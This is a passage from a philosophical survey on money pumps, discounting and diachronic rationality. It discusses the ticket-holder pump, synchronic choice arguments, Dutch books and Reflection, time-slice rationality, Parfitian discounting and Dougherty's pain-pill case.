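| Years 3 and 4 | 1 year | $3.33 | $10.00 |
| Years 3.49 and 3.51 | 1 week | $0.11 | $0.11 |

A longer gap usually earns him more, but not always. He does slightly better by starting in the middle of the second year than by starting in year 0, when both payments are so far off that she values neither ticket highly.

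The pump works however short the gap between offers. Close to year 3.5, the value of S to her rises by about $26.67 a year and the value of L by $16 a year. The trader can therefore charge at most about $10.67 in total for each year between his offers, provided that one comes just before the switch and the other just after. With offers seventeen hours apart, he could still charge a cent each time. With offers a minute apart, the total would be about a five-hundredth of a cent, which is too little to collect. But if the tickets paid $60 million and $100 million, and she still valued every dollar equally, he could charge about $20 in total with offers a minute apart.

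With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the trader can make more money by trading quickly. Take the earlier example, where β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that a payment counts as immediate only on the day it arrives. The day before S pays out, its holder values S at about $36 and L at about $54, so she would pay up to $18 to exchange S for L. The next day, she values S at $60 and L still at $54, so she would pay up to $6 to change back. The trader can make $24 in a day. If he had offered the first exchange in year 0, she would have paid at most $11.81 for it, and he would have made less than $18 in total.

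So the delay can raise or lower the trader's profit, but the reversal comes from the woman's discount function. If slow pumps didn't count, trades made a day apart would count against her and trades made four years apart would not, although she discounts in the same way in both cases.

### Preferences held at one time

Still, one reason to require quick trades is that they are better evidence of what a person wants at any one time. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that the professor will change his mind about at least one pair of contracts. If the dean makes his three offers a year apart, the chance that the professor's preferences change between the first offer and the last is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If the dean makes them all within ten minutes, the chance is about four in a million. Someone who saw only the trades would have good reason to think the professor had cyclic preferences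 if the offers came within ten minutes, but much less reason if they came a year apart.

A charge of inconsistency is clearest when someone holds the conflicting preferences at the same time. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis making the corresponding point about Dutch books. Lewis says the trouble with a person who is vulnerable to one is that she has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". At least one of those opinions must be wrong if she holds both at once, but if she held one last year and holds the other now, she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

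Lewis applied his diagnosis to bets made at different times as well as to bets made all at once. But the diagnosis is harder to apply to preferences. Evidence can require someone to revise a belief in a particular way, so we can sometimes say that her new belief conflicts with how she should have responded to the evidence. It is much harder to say how her liking for rank or for early payments should change, and so much harder to show that a later preference contradicts an earlier one.

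This is a good reason to want the person to hold the preferences at the same time, but a time limit on the trades is a poor way to ensure that. We could instead ask the professor each spring to rank every pair of contracts. If he gives the same three answers each year, his preferences were cyclic throughout, even though the dean took two years to exploit them. The ticket holder would never give conflicting answers on any one day, even if she had paid the trader twice within a week. A time limit could therefore exclude the professor and admit the ticket holder, even though only his preferences conflict at a single time.

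The forum participant's wording can also be read in a way that avoids this difficulty, because exchanges that "would all be accepted at the same time" need not take place at the same time. For a series of trades that lasted years, we can ask whether the person would have agreed to each of them, considered separately, on one afternoon. The professor would have, but the ticket holder would not, because at year 3.49 she wants to exchange S for L and would refuse the opposite exchange. On this reading, the requirement is about the person's preferences rather than when the trades take place. Actual speed is then a useful rule of thumb when we can see only what people bought and sold.

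### A choice with no trades

If the aim is to test a person's preferences at one time, it may be better to drop the trades. Gustafsson proposed this in a 2013 article, where he called the usual, time-extended money pump irrelevant to the case against cyclic preferences. As Levy presents the argument, Mr. S. must choose once from all three contracts, and whichever he takes, he would rather have one of the others.

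This is called the synchronic argument, because everything in it happens at the same time. Nobody offers Mr. S. a second trade, so he has nothing to foresee and no plan to stick to. He also loses no money, but Gustafsson saw the money only as a vivid way to show the fault. Davidson and colleagues had made a similar argument before they introduced the paid trades, and Gustafsson has since cited a 1964 version by the economist Gordon Tullock.

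Levy replies that a person's preferences between each pair of three options do not settle what he prefers when all three are available. He uses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks it would look cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, but if he chooses Rome over climbing, he will seem cultured and not cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome, because he no longer prefers staying at home to Rome when the option of mountaineering would make staying at home look cowardly.

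Gustafsson anticipated part of this, arguing that we don't need to know which contract Mr. S. would choose. We can stipulate that he has to choose one, and whichever he chooses, he will prefer another. But as Levy points out, this stipulation guarantees only that Mr. S. will choose. To conclude that he will prefer another contract, we have to assume that his preferences between pairs still apply. Some decision theorists assume this, on the principle that anyone who ever chooses one option over another will never choose the second while the first is available. Maurice breaks that principle, since he chooses home when the only alternative is Rome but chooses Rome when all three options are available. Levy thinks such cases are common and the principle is therefore implausible.

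One could answer that Maurice's preferences are not cyclic, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Levy accepts that this may be true of Maurice, but like Gustafsson he thinks there has to be some limit on such fine distinctions. He therefore considers a case where getting C instead of A differs from getting C instead of B only in what else was on offer, and the person has to treat the two as equivalent. This person's preferences really are cyclic. Yet Levy says the person can choose A from all three and be satisfied, because preferring C to A when they are the only options does not commit someone to preferring C when B is also available.

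That last step is hard to accept. If it makes no difference whether he got C instead of A or instead of B, it is unclear why it should matter that he could have had either. His satisfaction would also be fragile. If he chose A and B then became unavailable, he would pay to exchange A for C, although neither had changed. The dean makes his money this way, by never offering the professor more than two contracts at once. A series of such offers, whether fast or slow, makes a person act on each of his pairwise preferences, which a single choice from three may not do.

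Levy also suggests that someone with cyclic preferences could choose at random. A commenter on *Money pumping* had cited a more precise version by the mathematician Peter Fishburn, who noted that there may be a lottery among the three options that the person prefers to each of them, or at least one to which they prefer nothing else. If Mr. S.'s three preferences are equally strong, he has no reason on balance to prefer A to a lottery that gives him an equal chance of each contract. The lottery might give him C, which he prefers to A, or B, which he likes less than A by the same amount, or A itself. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so he can choose the lottery without preferring anything else. But after the draw, he will hold one of the contracts and prefer another. Armstrong replied to the commenter that he could still pump such a person if he were the only trader and offered only the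 three original options.

Gustafsson's later discussion also gives a rule for choosing from a cycle. The rule rejects an option if the person prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. It allows the professor to choose A, B or C. It forbids A⁻, which is A minus a fee, because he prefers A to both A⁻ and B, the only contract that A⁻ beats. So if he chose among all the contracts at once, he would never pay for what he could have for free. He does so only when the offers come one after another, even if he uses the same rule to plan his trades. He first plans to end with B, which the rule permits. But once he has B, A is no longer available, so he chooses A⁻ over B and pays the fee.

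The synchronic argument therefore gives up the feature that made the money pump persuasive. Someone may reply to it that a person choosing among three attractive jobs will often be a little dissatisfied, and that this is no great failing, but it is harder to say the same about paying $60 for nothing.

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, goes further than Levy and denies that a synchronic version is possible. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, we can combine these comparisons into a single ranking. Piper argues that Gustafsson treats Mr. S.'s comparisons as if we could combine them in a similar way, which is impossible because they are cyclic. This is clearest if, as the theory of revealed preference holds, what people prefer is what they choose. If Mr. S. then takes A when B and C are also available, he has shown that he prefers A to both, and he has no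 hidden preference for C to make him dissatisfied. Piper concludes that cyclic choice must happen over time, and that the two best-known ways of avoiding the pump, which both depend on what a person does over time, are still relevant.

Piper's conclusion is more convincing about choices than about preferences. Mr. S. can be disposed now to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if he can reveal all three preferences only by choosing more than once. Similarly, a glass can be fragile now even if it takes a later blow to show it. If Piper is right about the choices, though, anyone who wants to observe a money pump has to allow some time to pass, and the argument doesn't establish how much.

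Removing time altogether also changes the result for the ticket holder. On any one day, she could choose between the tickets and be satisfied with her choice. She would never choose S with 20 cents less if it were also offered, though she ends up with it after a week of trading. Under the synchronic argument, the professor is at fault but the ticket holder is not.

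## Does a loss spread over years count against one person, or is it a conflict between earlier and later selves?

A critic of the ticket holder's preferences has to compare what she wants in year 0 with what she wants in year 4. The ticket holder may reply that two different people, who shared the same money, made the two trades. Philosophers have debated the same reply in the theory of belief, where an earlier and a later self disagree about probabilities.

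### Matching one's future beliefs

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a principle called Reflection, which requires a person's present beliefs to match the beliefs she expects to have later. Suppose P is her probability today and P′ is her probability next month. Then, for any claim H and any number k that she thinks P′(H) might equal,

P(H, given that P′(H) = k) = k.

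This is usually sensible, because next month she will know what she knows now and perhaps more. If she is sure that tomorrow's forecast will leave her 80% confident of rain, she has no reason to be less confident tonight. But the principle also requires her to trust her future judgement even when she has good reason not to, such as when she expects to be brainwashed into doubting a true claim (Rabinowicz's example) or knows she will be drunk (Callender's).

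Van Fraassen showed that a bookie can construct a diachronic Dutch book against anyone who violates Reflection, even someone with good grounds for doing so. The woman described earlier violated Reflection on good grounds, because she thought her beliefs might get worse, and she lost $1 to a bookie whatever happened.

She could protect herself by obeying Reflection, but she would then have to adopt today the mistaken opinion she expects to hold next month. Rabinowicz uses such cases to support his view that preferences, too, can be well grounded even when acting on them loses money.

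### Two people with one bank account

In 1991, David Christensen made a related objection, which Rabinowicz adopts. Suppose a wife thinks a horse has a 75% chance of winning, while her husband thinks the chance is 50%. They share a bank account. A bookie sells the wife a bet for $15 that pays $20 if the horse wins, then buys it back from the husband for $10. Each makes a trade that is fair by their own estimate, but together they lose $5 whether or not the horse wins.

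Nobody would say that a wife has to adopt her husband's odds because a bookie could profit from the difference. Rabinowicz cites a proof by Donald Gillies that a bookie can profit in this way from any group with shared money whose members assign different probabilities, even if they know they disagree. If the couple's loss does not show that either spouse is irrational, it is unclear why a similar loss should show that one person is irrational when her opinion changes between two bets.

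Rabinowicz extends the comparison to preferences. Suppose the couple has booked a holiday at a lake. The wife prefers the mountains to the lake and the lake to the city, while the husband prefers the city to the mountains. A travel agent charges the wife $20 to change the booking to the mountains, charges the husband $20 to change it to the city, and charges the wife another $20 to change it back to the lake. The couple is $60 poorer and has the holiday they started with, but neither has cyclic preferences.

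The ticket pump fits this pattern. Suppose a sister and brother jointly own ticket S. The sister values the tickets as the ticket holder does in year 0, at $12 for S and $16.67 for L. The brother values them as she does in year 4, at $60 for S and $50 for L. The sister gives a trader S and $1 in exchange for L, and the brother then gives him L and $1 in exchange for S. The siblings still have S, but they are $2 poorer. The trader could repeat these exchanges the same afternoon, because both sets of preferences exist at once. The ticket holder's year 4 preferences replace her year 0 preferences, so the trader can complete only one round with her for each pair of tickets.

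An exponential discounter's earlier and later selves never disagree in this way, because her ranking of two dated payments doesn't depend on when she compares them. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, points out that Strotz was more or less looking for this kind of discounting, with a rate that a person would reaffirm at every date. Requiring people to discount exponentially therefore comes close to requiring their selves at different dates to agree.

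### Levi's reply

Isaac Levi replied more directly to diachronic Dutch books, arguing in 1988, as Rabinowicz reports, that a person who foresees the whole series of bets can refuse the early ones and so never face the later ones that she now thinks too expensive. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), Levi argued more generally that the threat of becoming a money pump does not prove either that rational preferences contain no cycles or that rational people must update their beliefs by the standard rule.

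Brian Skyrms replied in 1993 that Levi assumed the bookie would go home after a refusal. If the bookie will be back next month regardless, Skyrms wrote, "Seeing it coming does not help." Rabinowicz notes that van Fraassen never stated this assumption about the bookie, which made Levi's objection possible. Skyrms believed that he and Levi by then largely agreed.

Levi's reply protects the ticket holder if she has only S, but not if she has one ticket of each kind and the trader will make both offers regardless. In that case, the comparison with two people becomes quite exact:

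| What she does | Value to her in year 0 | Value to her in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trades only in year 0, and holds two L | $32.33 | $100 |
| Trades in neither year, and holds S and L | $28.67 | $110 |
| Trades in both years, and holds S and L | $27.47 | $109 |
| Trades only in year 4, and holds two S | $23.80 | $119 |

The year 4 values leave out the dollar she may already have spent. In each year, she does better by making that year's trade, whatever she does in the other year. But in both years she would rather make neither trade than make both. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When two people face one, many theorists blame the situation for the bad result rather than calling either person's choice irrational.

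### Rationality at a single moment

Brian Hedden takes this further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). On his view, called time-slice rationality, every requirement of rationality concerns what a person is like at one moment. Her past and future attitudes matter only as information, as other people's attitudes do. Hedden argues for this partly from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine makes two copies of someone, it may be unclear whether either copy is the original person, but each can still work out what to believe from the evidence it has.

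On this view, the ticket holder's change of mind breaks no rule. In year 0, she should treat her year 4 self as she would treat a brother who will control the ticket by then, predicting what that self will do and making the best of it. She can still be irrational in year 0, for example if she ignores plenty of evidence that she will swap back. The professor can also be irrational, because he holds all three of his preferences at the same time.

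A time-slice theorist need not approve of someone who changes her mind every few minutes and never finishes anything, but does not count her as irrational, since many people fail to get what they want without being irrational. The theorist can still say that such a person will do badly, and that each morning she has good reason to look for ways to steady herself.

One could try to rule out the ticket holder's change of mind without ruling out changes of taste. Callender describes a principle, which Hedden considered and rejected, that only a person's ultimate preferences, meaning those between fully specified possibilities, must stay the same. Callender's favourite ice cream used to be coffee and is now chocolate, but he may always have had the same ultimate preference for whichever flavour he would enjoy most at the time. The ticket holder can't use this defence. In year 0, she prefers a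 future with $100 in year 5 to an otherwise identical future with $60 in year 4, and in year 4 she prefers the second future to the first. Callender objects that nobody can test such a principle, because one can always invent a constant preference behind an apparent change. That is a serious problem for economists who study real choices, but not for the ticket holder's case, where we have stipulated that nothing else changes.

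### How one person differs from a couple

The ticket holder bears both losses herself, but this does not yet distinguish her case from the couple's. She pays $1 in year 0 and another $1 in year 4, and she receives whatever the ticket pays. The couple also bears its losses jointly, since every dollar comes out of the shared account.

A more important difference is that people make plans and carry them out later. The ticket holder can form an intention in year 0 and act on it in year 4, whereas a wife can't usually form an intention for her husband to act on. Rabinowicz accepts that some unity over time is part of being a creature that plans, but he thinks this unity need not extend very far. He compares self-control over the years to harmony in a family, which is desirable but not rationally required of each member.

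Edward McClennen suggests that a plan should be a fair compromise among the selves who will carry it out. In the betting example, today's self likes both of the bookie's bets but not the later sale of the second one, while next month's self likes the first bet and the sale but not the second bet. Rabinowicz suggests that they might compromise by taking only the first bet. The holder of one S and one L could similarly compromise by refusing both swaps, since in both years she prefers refusing both to making both. If she can carry out this plan and still doesn't, the result is much harder to blame on two selves who could not cooperate.

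The comparison with beliefs also has a weakness. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has a reason to distrust her later opinion. Magnus Jiborn and McClennen pointed out to Rabinowicz that a person with cyclic preferences has no such reason, because he expects his preferences to stay as they are. The ticket holder does expect her preferences to change, but only because the payments will be closer. In year 4, she will still know everything she knows now, and nothing will have damaged her judgement.

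A critic can add that both of the ticket holder's trades come from one rule, the weight of 1/(1 + delay), which she follows at every date. The wife and husband have two different opinions, neither of which produces the other. The ticket holder could work out in year 0 that her rule will lead her to reverse the trade she is about to make, so it is misleading to describe her as two people with different tastes.

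But two people can also frustrate each other by following the same rule. If two neighbours each always put their own interests first, both will sometimes end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A time-slice theorist can say that the ticket holder's rule is similar, since it tells her at each date to favour what is close to that date. This defence depends on her later self being enough like another person to make it reasonable to favour her present self.

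### Caring less about a distant self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that two relations, connectedness and continuity, give a person special reason to care about her own future. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as memories, beliefs, character traits, and intentions that she later carries out. If she sees a red car in the morning and remembers it in the afternoon, that is one connection. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. At eighty, she may have forgotten almost everything about her life at twenty, but an unbroken chain still links the two ages.

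Unlike continuity, connectedness comes in degrees, and it usually weakens over time. In a passage that Ahmed quotes, Parfit concludes, "I can rationally care less about my further future." His reason for discounting is that these links weaken, not that time passes. Podgorski's case of the memory-suspending pill, described earlier, is meant to show that weaker links do not justify less concern. Ahmed's objection applies even if they do. He argues that a person who discounts because of weaker links would do so in a way that lets a trader exploit her.

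His argument concerns well-being instead of money, and it follows a woman called Alice:

1. Alice cares about a future day in proportion to the connections between her present self and her self on that day.
2. Some connections fade faster than others. In Ahmed's deliberately exaggerated example, memories and character traits each make up half of her connections at the start. She loses half of the remaining memories and a fifth of the remaining traits each day.
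3. Each further day of delay therefore multiplies her concern by an average of 0.5 and 0.8, weighted by the memories and traits that remain. For the delay between day 1 and day 2, the factor is (0.25 + 0.64)/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.68. For the delay between day 2 and day 3, it is 0.72. As the memories disappear, the factor rises towards 0.8.
4. She measures her connections from whichever day it is. By Tuesday she has fresh memories, which will fade as quickly as Monday's did, so she applies the same factors again, starting from Tuesday.
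5. On Monday, she discounts the delay between Wednesday and Thursday by 0.72. On Tuesday, she discounts the same delay by 0.68.

Ahmed compares Alice's connections to a lump of material that is half polonium-212, which decays very quickly, and half uranium-235, which decays very slowly. The lump shrinks quickly at first, but soon almost all that remains is uranium, so it shrinks more and more slowly.

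A trader can exploit even the small difference between 0.72 and 0.68. Suppose Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, he offers her 28 more units on Thursday in exchange for 20 of Wednesday's. To her, the 28 units are worth about 20.04 of Wednesday's, so she accepts. On Tuesday, he offers her 19.9 units on Wednesday in exchange for 29 of Thursday's, which are now worth only about 19.85 to her. She accepts again and ends up with 59.9 units on Wednesday and 59 on Thursday. She is worse off on both days and no better off on any other day.

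Ahmed adds that foresight would not help her. If the Tuesday offer will come whatever she does on Monday, she is in the same position as the woman with two tickets, and it is in her interest on Monday to accept the first offer.

Taking continuity into account doesn't remove the problem. If Alice gives continuity a fixed weight, it works like an extra connection that never fades. With half the weight on continuity, the two factors become 0.88 and 0.91, so she is more patient, but the factors still differ. If continuity is only a condition for caring about a future self at all, it makes no difference while the chain is unbroken. She could instead weight each day by her confidence that the chain will last until then. That can give a constant factor, but it is a discount for risk, and Parfit's argument was meant to justify discounting a future she is certain to have.

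Alice could avoid the trader if she became more patient over time in just the right way, like the woman who attaches her weights to calendar years. Ahmed replies that Parfit's reasoning gives her no ground for doing this. Her links to the following week may be just as strong on one date as on another, so her age or the date shouldn't affect how much she discounts that week. (Ahmed uses the word "stationarity" for being equally patient at all times, which Halevy calls time invariance.)

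One could also object that nobody can be expected to know how quickly her memories fade. Ahmed answers that Parfit's argument was about how people should discount, so it should hold for someone who did know. In any case, Alice needs to know only that some connections last longer than others. The same arithmetic applies if the mind contains a patient system and an impatient one, as some psychologists think. A person who averages the two does not discount at a constant rate, even if each system does, and a trader can leave her worse off by the standards of both.

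The steps about fading connections seem sound. Ahmed is more cautious about the last step, from exploitation to irrationality, and says only that being open to this kind of loss is a reason to call Alice's preferences irrational. A follower of Parfit can resist that step. If fading connections justify less concern, Alice's valuations on Monday and Tuesday are each correct for the self who makes them, and her loss is like the couple's. Ahmed's argument would then show that Parfit's reasons can create conflict between a person's earlier and later selves, but it wouldn't show that those reasons are bad.

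This defence is weakest when the trades come close together. A person shares nearly all her beliefs and character traits with her self of the day before, so Parfit's standard counts the two as strongly connected. If she is worse off on Wednesday and Thursday because of what she did on Monday and Tuesday, it is hard to call this a conflict between different people. After four years the description is more plausible, though still only partly true of most adults. The ticket holder can't rely on it when the trader makes his two offers within a week, because her ranking has reversed but almost nothing else about her has changed.

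### Callender's case against the exponential standard

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational. He first gives what he considers the best argument for the usual view that discounting should be exponential. On this argument, a person's preferences should be time-invariant, because it would be arbitrary for the mere date to affect them, and time-consistent, because otherwise a trader could exploit her. By Halevy's result, these two properties imply stationarity, which implies exponential discounting given some standard assumptions. Callender rejects both halves of the argument.

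Callender responds to the threat of exploitation by arguing that a trader can profit from a woman's preference reversal only if the trader knows that it is coming and at what prices she will trade. We seldom meet such traders, and it may be rational to assume that we won't. She may also never reach the point where her discounting causes trouble. Callender compares someone whose weights for three successive periods are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with someone whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. Only the first could be an exponential discounter, but if each period lasts for decades, the two may never encounter a trade on which they would choose differently.

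Callender's deeper objection is that people change. If someone bought a bright orange car because he had preferred that colour ten years earlier, we would find him odd rather than admire his consistency. Over time a person learns, forgets, and develops new tastes and values, so Callender doubts that her later preferences have to match her earlier ones. He cites a 2017 study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in which 43.4% of the subjects were not time-consistent. Only about half of those subjects also violated stationarity. The others were more likely to be short of cash, and some had suffered unexpected losses of income. Changing one's mind after such a loss may be rational.

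Callender also doubts that we can separate time from everything that comes with it. He never filled the tank of a car that he expected to break down soon, and an older person may reasonably hesitate to buy a roof that will outlast her. People who face early death, scarce food or unsafe housing may do best by discounting steeply and hyperbolically. He thinks that we should treat distance in time like distance in space. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump or a hiking trail, but nobody expects a single rate to cover all such preferences. (He also cites Ahmed as defending discounting for weaker personal identity, which is the reverse of Ahmed's conclusion.)

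These examples show that a rational person's discount function need not be exponential, but few of them show that preference reversals are rational. Sozou's model implies that someone who discounts because of an unknown danger becomes more patient as she survives it, so, as Ahmed notes, she never reverses her preference. Someone who plans around her expected lifespan can keep to a fixed schedule of weights. The Nigerian subjects who lost income had learned something new. In all these cases a person can discount at a changing rate, or change her mind for a good reason, without being in the ticket holder's position.

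The best answer to Callender is therefore to give up the exponential standard and defend a narrower claim about cases like the ticket holder's. She learns nothing new, her needs do not change, and she knows in advance what the trader will offer and what she will do. It doesn't matter how rare such traders are, because in both year 0 and year 4 she would rather have one ticket of each kind and the $2 than just the tickets.

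Callender considers a retreat of this sort. He says that when someone sets an alarm clock in the evening, we can usually assume she will be much the same person in the morning and will still want her income, so it makes sense for her not to adopt preferences that sabotage her plans. He suspects that such situations are rare, and he points out that social scientists could never control for everything else that changes. That is a good reason not to diagnose irrationality from a discount curve, but a much weaker reason to excuse someone when we already know that nothing else has changed.

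Even the narrower claim assumes that a conflict between preferences held at two dates is a fault. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene doubts that it is a fault, at least of the same kind as a conflict at a single moment. He asks why a person should have to keep one discount rate all her life if different people may have different rates. In his account, economists disliked discounting but had given up criticising what people want, so they stretched the idea of inconsistency to cover it.

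Greene himself objects that how soon a pleasure comes shouldn't matter at all. He complains that Callender borrows the charge of arbitrariness from philosophers such as Sidgwick and Rawls, who opposed every positive discount rate. Their arguments therefore count against a constant positive rate too. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, has since derived stationarity from two premises that neutrality about time suggests. But a person who is neutral about time satisfies stationarity simply by not discounting, so the derivation does little to defend someone who discounts at 25% a year.

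Callender's point about ageing and risk doesn't refute Greene either. Greene says that even if nobody prefers an earlier benefit only because it is earlier, its being earlier may still be one of a person's reasons, and a bad one. Someone who likes a chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to give her food poisoning has one good reason and one bad one. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, likewise denies that the charge of arbitrariness applies only to pure time preferences. He adds that we shouldn't stop holding a person's preferences to a rational standard just because it is difficult to find out what they contain.

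If Greene is right, the ticket holder's mistake is giving up $100 for $60 in year 4 merely to have the money a year sooner. She would make the same mistake if she had never met the trader. A woman with a constant discount factor of 0.5 makes it in both year 0 and year 4, although no trader can money-pump her.

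## Are there slow pumps that do not depend on discount rates?

The ticket holder lost her $2 because she cared less about payments the further off they were. Philosophers have described two slow losses that don't depend on impatience. In one, a hospital patient who cares equally about every future day takes two pills that together guarantee her an extra minute of pain. In the other, a man turns up a dial once a week for about nineteen years and ends up in a state he would give up a fortune to escape.

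### Two pills and an extra minute of pain

Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them. In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, Dougherty (2011) adapts a case of Parfit's. A patient will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday, and will then forget it for several days. On Monday she hopes for the shorter operation. But if she wakes on Wednesday not knowing which one she is having, she hopes she has already had the longer one. She has future bias: she prefers pain to be in the past and pleasure in the future, even if that means more pain or less pleasure overall.

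Dougherty argues that this preference can affect the choices of someone who is also risk-averse, even though nobody can move an operation into the past. A risk-averse person, in his sense, will always accept a slightly worse average result in a 50–50 gamble to narrow the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. For example, she might exchange a lottery ticket that pays either $20 or nothing for one that pays either $10.50 or $8.50, although this lowers her average payout by 50 cents.

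In Dougherty's main case, a patient enters the hospital on Monday with an equal chance of two courses of surgery. The early course is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course is three painful hours on Thursday. Any operation gives her amnesia for several days, but a calendar by her bed always shows the date.

She knows that she will have the chance to take two pills, each of which works only on the day of the offer:

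- On Monday, Help Early shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course, and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late course.
- On Wednesday, Help Late lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course, and shortens it by 30 minutes if she is on the late course.

The table gives the pain she cares about on each day, in hours and minutes:

| Pills she takes | Monday: early / late course | Gap | Wednesday: early / late course | Gap |
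|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5:00 / 3:00 | 2:00 | 1:00 / 3:00 | 2:00 |
| Help Early only | 4:31 / 3:31 | 1:00 | 0:31 / 3:31 | 3:00 |
| Help Late only | 5:30 / 2:30 | 3:00 | 1:30 / 2:30 | 1:00 |
| Both | 5:01 / 3:01 | 2:00 | 1:01 / 3:01 | 2:00 |

On Monday all the surgery is still to come, so the early course is the worse one. Help Early narrows the gap between the courses by an hour but adds one minute to her average pain, which Dougherty assumes she will accept. (If she would accept only a smaller increase, he can adjust the pill.) By Wednesday she no longer cares about Tuesday's surgery, so the late course is now the worse one. Help Late narrows the gap by an hour without changing her average future pain. She takes both pills and, whichever course she is on, suffers an extra minute on Thursday with nothing in return.

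### Why the second pill has to wait

On Monday the patient would refuse Help Late, because on its own it would widen the gap from two hours to three. She wants it only once any surgery on Tuesday is over. She also has to be unsure whether she had the surgery, because if she knew which course she was on, she would have no risk left to insure against.

The same scheme could work in an afternoon instead of two days if the pain lasted minutes rather than hours and a drug quickly erased the memory. But it must last long enough for the early pain to happen, whereas the ticket pump works however short the gap between offers.

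Whether the pain pump is free of discounting depends on what we count as discounting. The patient may care as much about pain in ten years as about pain on Thursday, so the pump doesn't require her to discount the future. But Callender calls future bias "past discounting" and points out that, like ordinary impatience, it depends on when an event occurs relative to the present. On Monday, an hour of pain on Tuesday matters as much to the patient as an hour on Thursday, but by Wednesday the hour on Tuesday doesn't matter to her at all. Callender thinks economists would have to call this irrational by the standard they apply to future discounting. A constant discount factor would not produce it. Extended into the past, a factor of 0.8 a year would make last year's pain count for 1.25 times as much as today's, which is the opposite of future bias. The pain pump therefore requires a preference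 that changes as time passes, even though it doesn't require impatience.

### Could she refuse one of the pills?

The patient can work out on Monday that taking both pills will leave her a minute worse off. But like the woman who held one ticket of each kind, she has no reason to refuse either offer. Help Early on Monday and Help Late on Wednesday each narrow the gap by an hour, whether or not she takes the other pill.

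Dougherty notes that the agent's Monday and Wednesday preferences form a prisoner's dilemma, as the ticket holder's did. On both days she would rather take neither pill than both, but she never gets to choose between those two.

She could avoid the loss if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill. Dougherty accepts this but points out that the same ability would save someone with cyclic preferences from an ordinary money pump. So anyone who dismisses the pain pump for this reason would also have to stop using money pumps against cyclic preferences.

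### Which preference is to blame?

Dougherty hesitantly blames future bias. The only defense he can find for preferring a pain to be past is that it would then be over, which repeats the preference instead of justifying it. Still, he doubts that anyone could be indifferent between having a root canal a minute from now and having already had it.

One alternative is to blame risk aversion. Risk aversion about money is easy to explain, since an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. But Podgorski reports that Greene and Meghan Sullivan object to extending this explanation to pain. On the standard theory, a person who prefers a certain hour of pain to a 50–50 chance of two hours or none must regard two hours as more than twice as bad as one. Greene and Sullivan think this is a mistake, because twice as much pain is exactly twice as bad. Podgorski replies that it may not be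 irrational to care about pain out of proportion to its badness. He adds that some theories of rational choice, such as Lara Buchak's, allow people to care about risk itself. That reply may defend the patient in Dougherty's example, but Dougherty's argument then depends on a disputed view of risk.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (2023) favours another explanation, that future bias and risk aversion are each acceptable but irrational together. Each of the professor's three preferences is likewise acceptable on its own. Dougherty considered this answer but found it ad hoc, because he couldn't see what was special about the combination. Yet the table shows how the two preferences interact. Risk aversion makes the patient give something up to improve the worse outcome, and future bias changes which outcome she considers worse. This explanation may still help Dougherty, because any predictable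 change of that kind could leave her worse off, whether or not it came from future bias, and her risk aversion may simply be what makes the change harmful.

The same paper describes an experiment with a version of Dougherty's case. The researchers recruited 100 philosophy students and excluded 25 who misunderstood the set-up. Of the other 75, 37 took the first pill, 34 took the second and 19 took both. The researchers had expected most students to take both. They also thought that if few people combined the two preferences, it might be because people sensed something wrong with the combination. But they found no link between the choices, as about half of the students who took each pill also took the other. They therefore saw no sign that future bias gets people into more trouble than risk aversion does.

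These results are weak evidence about what people prefer. If all 75 students had tossed a coin for each pill, we would also expect about 19 of them to take both. Some may have refused the second pill because they saw that taking both would mean an extra minute of pain. A future-biased student who didn't mind risk had no reason to take the second pill, since it left her average future pain unchanged.

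### Future bias without risk aversion

In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Greene and Sullivan give a different argument against future bias. They argue that people who consider it irrational to favour the near future should also consider it irrational to favour the future over the past. In one example, Jack has won a free dinner and can choose any evening in the next week, all of which suit him equally well. If he eats on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish he had picked a later date, because the pleasure would still be ahead of him. He can avoid this regret only by choosing the last evening.

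Greene and Sullivan hold that it is irrational to choose something you know you will regret when another option would never cause you regret. On this principle, Jack has to wait until the last evening, and if the offer has no deadline, he may never eat. The principle can also make someone give up pleasure. Suppose a woman can have two chocolates now or one tomorrow. If she eats the two now, she will soon wish she still had one to come, so she may choose the one tomorrow.

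*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* points out that their argument has the same structure as Dougherty's, with a wish to avoid regret in place of risk aversion. A defender of future bias can therefore reject the principle about regret. Jack's wish on Tuesday is no evidence that Monday was a bad choice, since he would feel the same after dinner on almost any other evening. His regret may also be slight and soon fade, and if he is even a little impatient, eating early may be worth the regret.

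In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) argues that rationality requires a person to adopt an exchange rate between experiences and other goods. Suppose a woman values an evening at a party exactly as much as an award from her profession. The day after the party, she would rather have had the award, which still matters to her, than a pleasure that is over. Her exchange rate has changed only because a day has passed. The argument doesn't assume that she dislikes risk or regret. But someone who thinks that past pleasures rightly matter less will expect the exchange rate to change, and will not see the change as a fault.

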